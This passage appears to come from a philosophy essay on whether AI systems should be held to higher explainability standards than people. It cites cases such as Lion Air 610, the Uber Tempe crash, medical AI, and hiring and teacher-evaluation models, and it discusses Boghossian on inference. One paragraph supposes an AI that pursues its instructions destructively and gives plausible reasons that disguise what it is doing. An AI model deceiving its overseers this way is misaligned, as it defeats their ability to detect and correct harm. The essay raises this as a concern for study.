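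We can examine a program's design much more easily than a brain's. The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that decision-makers should be as transparent as is reasonably practical, so we should expect more transparency from programs than from people. They discuss Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and a stability program pushed it down. An ordinary explanation, that the program "believed" the nose was too high and acted to lower it, is accurate but omits what engineers most needed to know, which is that the design relied on a single sensor.

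The argument works well for this program because people wrote its logic and could read it. It is weaker for a neural network, where knowing the number of layers and the training method doesn't explain why a lender refused a particular loan. An engineer can still save the network and rerun the case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that people can usually offer some explanation when asked later, but a machine keeps a record only if its designers built it to.

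A machine can't be punished by losing its job or going to prison. Zerilli and colleagues answer that we need punishment to correct bad motives, which machines don't have. This deals with deterrence, but somebody still has to work out who was responsible. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the Uber operator but not the company. The operator, who had been distracted, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, but only the system's own data revealed the software's part in the crash. If an ordinary driver had hit Elaine Herzberg while watching television, nobody would have needed such a detailed record to know whom to blame. When a machine decides, responsibility may be divided among the people who designed, sold and supervised it, and the reasons people ordinarily give are rarely enough to divide it fairly.

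**Unfamiliar errors.** In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but considers their opacity less dangerous than that of AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so we have a fair idea of how they go wrong. AI systems learn from very different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that fulfills its instructions in a strange way, by turning the universe into paper clips. Asking such a system for ordinary reasons wouldn't protect us, because it could give plausible ones that disguised what it was doing.

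*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) mentions a milder case, in which Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and made cars slow down on the highway. Human drivers get tired and distracted, but driving tests can assume they recognize the moon. The explanation "slowing for an orange light" would have revealed the mistake as soon as a car made it, but finding such mistakes in advance takes extensive testing or a much deeper understanding of the network.

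Unfamiliar errors therefore justify asking for more evidence about machines, and explanations are only one kind of evidence. Hill is too generous in calling human decision-making "safe", given how many disasters have come from familiar human motives. But Hill isn't applying a double standard, because the same standard would apply to a new kind of human whose thinking was as varied and unpredictable as AI's.

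### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers argue that we should use a machine if it gets better results than the alternatives, whether or not anyone can explain it. Buijsman attributes this view to Alex John London, who defended it for medicine in 2019.

London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London argues that when doctors know little about causes, testing whether a treatment works is more important than explaining it, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

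A well-known example seems to count against London. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues (2015) therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. Regulators should approve a system only for the task it was tested on.

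That is a sensible rule, but people have to notice that the two tasks are different. Caruana and colleagues noticed the problem because another program had learned a readable rule from the same records, that asthma lowers the risk of death. An accuracy score on those records would not have revealed the problem.

Buijsman also objects that an accurate machine doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person makes the final choice. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, because they put in less effort.

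These results show that a machine's accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. In Haag's analysis, explanations added very little to predictions on average. Buijsman proposes giving AI a supporting role in which the person can explain the final decision without having to explain the machine.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that we should ask which decisions need explaining, instead of which machines can explain themselves. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be silly to require children to be "explicable" in general, and Robbins thinks the same of AI.

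On this view, we should judge some systems only by their results. One such system listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins says it can't cause harm, since the operator might have missed any case it misses anyway. But if operators respond to a good system as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, they may listen less carefully and miss cases they would once have caught.

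Robbins argues that when a decision does need explaining, such as refusing a loan, an explanation is useful only if someone can check that the machine relied on acceptable considerations. But if we already know which considerations are acceptable, Robbins says, we can write them into an ordinary program without machine learning.

The catch is less serious than it looks. A lender may know that it is acceptable to consider income and debts but not race, and still not know how much weight to give a missed payment from three years ago. Machine learning can estimate that weight, and a person can still check the list of factors. It's also easier to recognize a bad reason than to write down every good one in advance.

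A column in the Indian newspaper Mint similarly argues that we should ask AI to prove its performance instead of explaining itself. An autonomous financial agent, for example, would have to stay within set risk limits, with continuous monitoring and a person able to step in. This would work for harms that someone can define in advance. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanations are most useful when nobody can fully specify what a good decision is. They also note that performance statistics can't settle who was at fault in a particular case.

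### Planning a life and contesting a decision

A person may need an explanation even from a reliable machine. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to identify poor teachers, and the city used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the firings. Even if the model were right 95% of the time, a fired teacher would have no way to find out whether it was wrong about them.

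Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to an explanation because they need it for "informed self-advocacy", which includes planning ahead under an institution's rules, contesting its mistakes and having a say in the rules. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of these things because he never learns what crime he is accused of or how the court works. The right applies to powerful institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. It applies whether or not they use computers, so this isn't an argument for holding machines to a higher standard than people.

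Without an explanation, evidence of unfair treatment may not be enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, which Vredenburgh doubts most applicants would have known to do. To contest the result, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job. Of the four tests, Vredenburgh is asking for warrant as well as usability.

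A right also must not impose too great a burden. Vredenburgh would let institutions describe their rules in general terms and give people free expert help in using them. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

General rules are easier to provide, but they may only approximate a complicated model, so a person could follow the published rule and still be refused. Vredenburgh accepts some approximation when an institution hands out benefits such as jobs. For serious harms and entitlements, the right to explanation would forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply.

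*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, rejects this right in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. But the reliability argument is a poor reason to reject it, because London's medical examples don't carry over well to institutions. A doctor and a patient both want a drug to work, and they can often see whether it has. An employer may have little interest in finding out that it fired the wrong teacher, and the teacher can't find out without the employer's help.

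### Does a machine infer at all?

This debate has so far assumed that machines have reasons to report, but some philosophers would say that a program like MYCIN never reasons. It does reason under the ISO/IEC definition, because it gets from premises to conclusions. Paul Boghossian (2014) argues in *What is inference?* that a person who infers something must also *take* the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this.

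The condition separates inference from association. Boghossian imagines a depressed person who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with "but there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but the person doesn't treat it as evidence for the second. The delivery robot's engine moves from "the gate is closed" and "no entry code" to "the short route is blocked". This is inference only if something in the robot counts as taking the first two to support the third.

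It's surprisingly hard to say what this "taking" is. The obvious answer is that it is a further belief, that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed what is wrong with this in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

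The Tortoise won't accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept another premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles needs D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. Adding a premise can't make anyone draw a conclusion, because they would still have to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion.

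Programmers avoid the regress by keeping the inference engine separate from the knowledge base. The engine moves from "if A then B" and A to B without having to look up a rule that permits the step. But if making the step is enough, taking seems to be only a reliable habit, which the depressed person has too. Boghossian suggests that taking consists of following a rule, but following a rule seems to require working out what it demands in the present case, which looks like another inference. He is left considering the possibility that we can't analyze rule-following any further.

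Clancey had a related doubt in April 1975, a few months after joining the MYCIN project, and wrote an essay about why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. Clancey knew what every word in the rule meant but not why the rule was correct. MYCIN held even less knowledge about the rule, and Clancey wondered how a program could be reasoning with a rule it didn't understand.

This standard is stricter than Boghossian's. A medical student who has learned the rule but never heard about stained teeth can still infer that a six-year-old shouldn't have tetracycline. The student takes the child's age and the rule to support the conclusion, without knowing what supports the rule. If understanding the rule were necessary, many physicians wouldn't be reasoning either, since Clancey found that they often couldn't justify rules they believed. So MYCIN's lack of information about teeth doesn't show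 that it failed to reason. A better argument would be that it didn't understand what "child" or "drug" meant, or that nothing in it counted as taking one statement to support another.

We can apply a standard for explanations without settling any of this, because none of the four tests requires the robot to take its premises to support anything. An engineer can delete a rule and rerun the case whether or not the robot truly infers. Meeting Boghossian's condition also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The people who chose between identical stockings could make inferences, but they were wrong about why they chose as they did.
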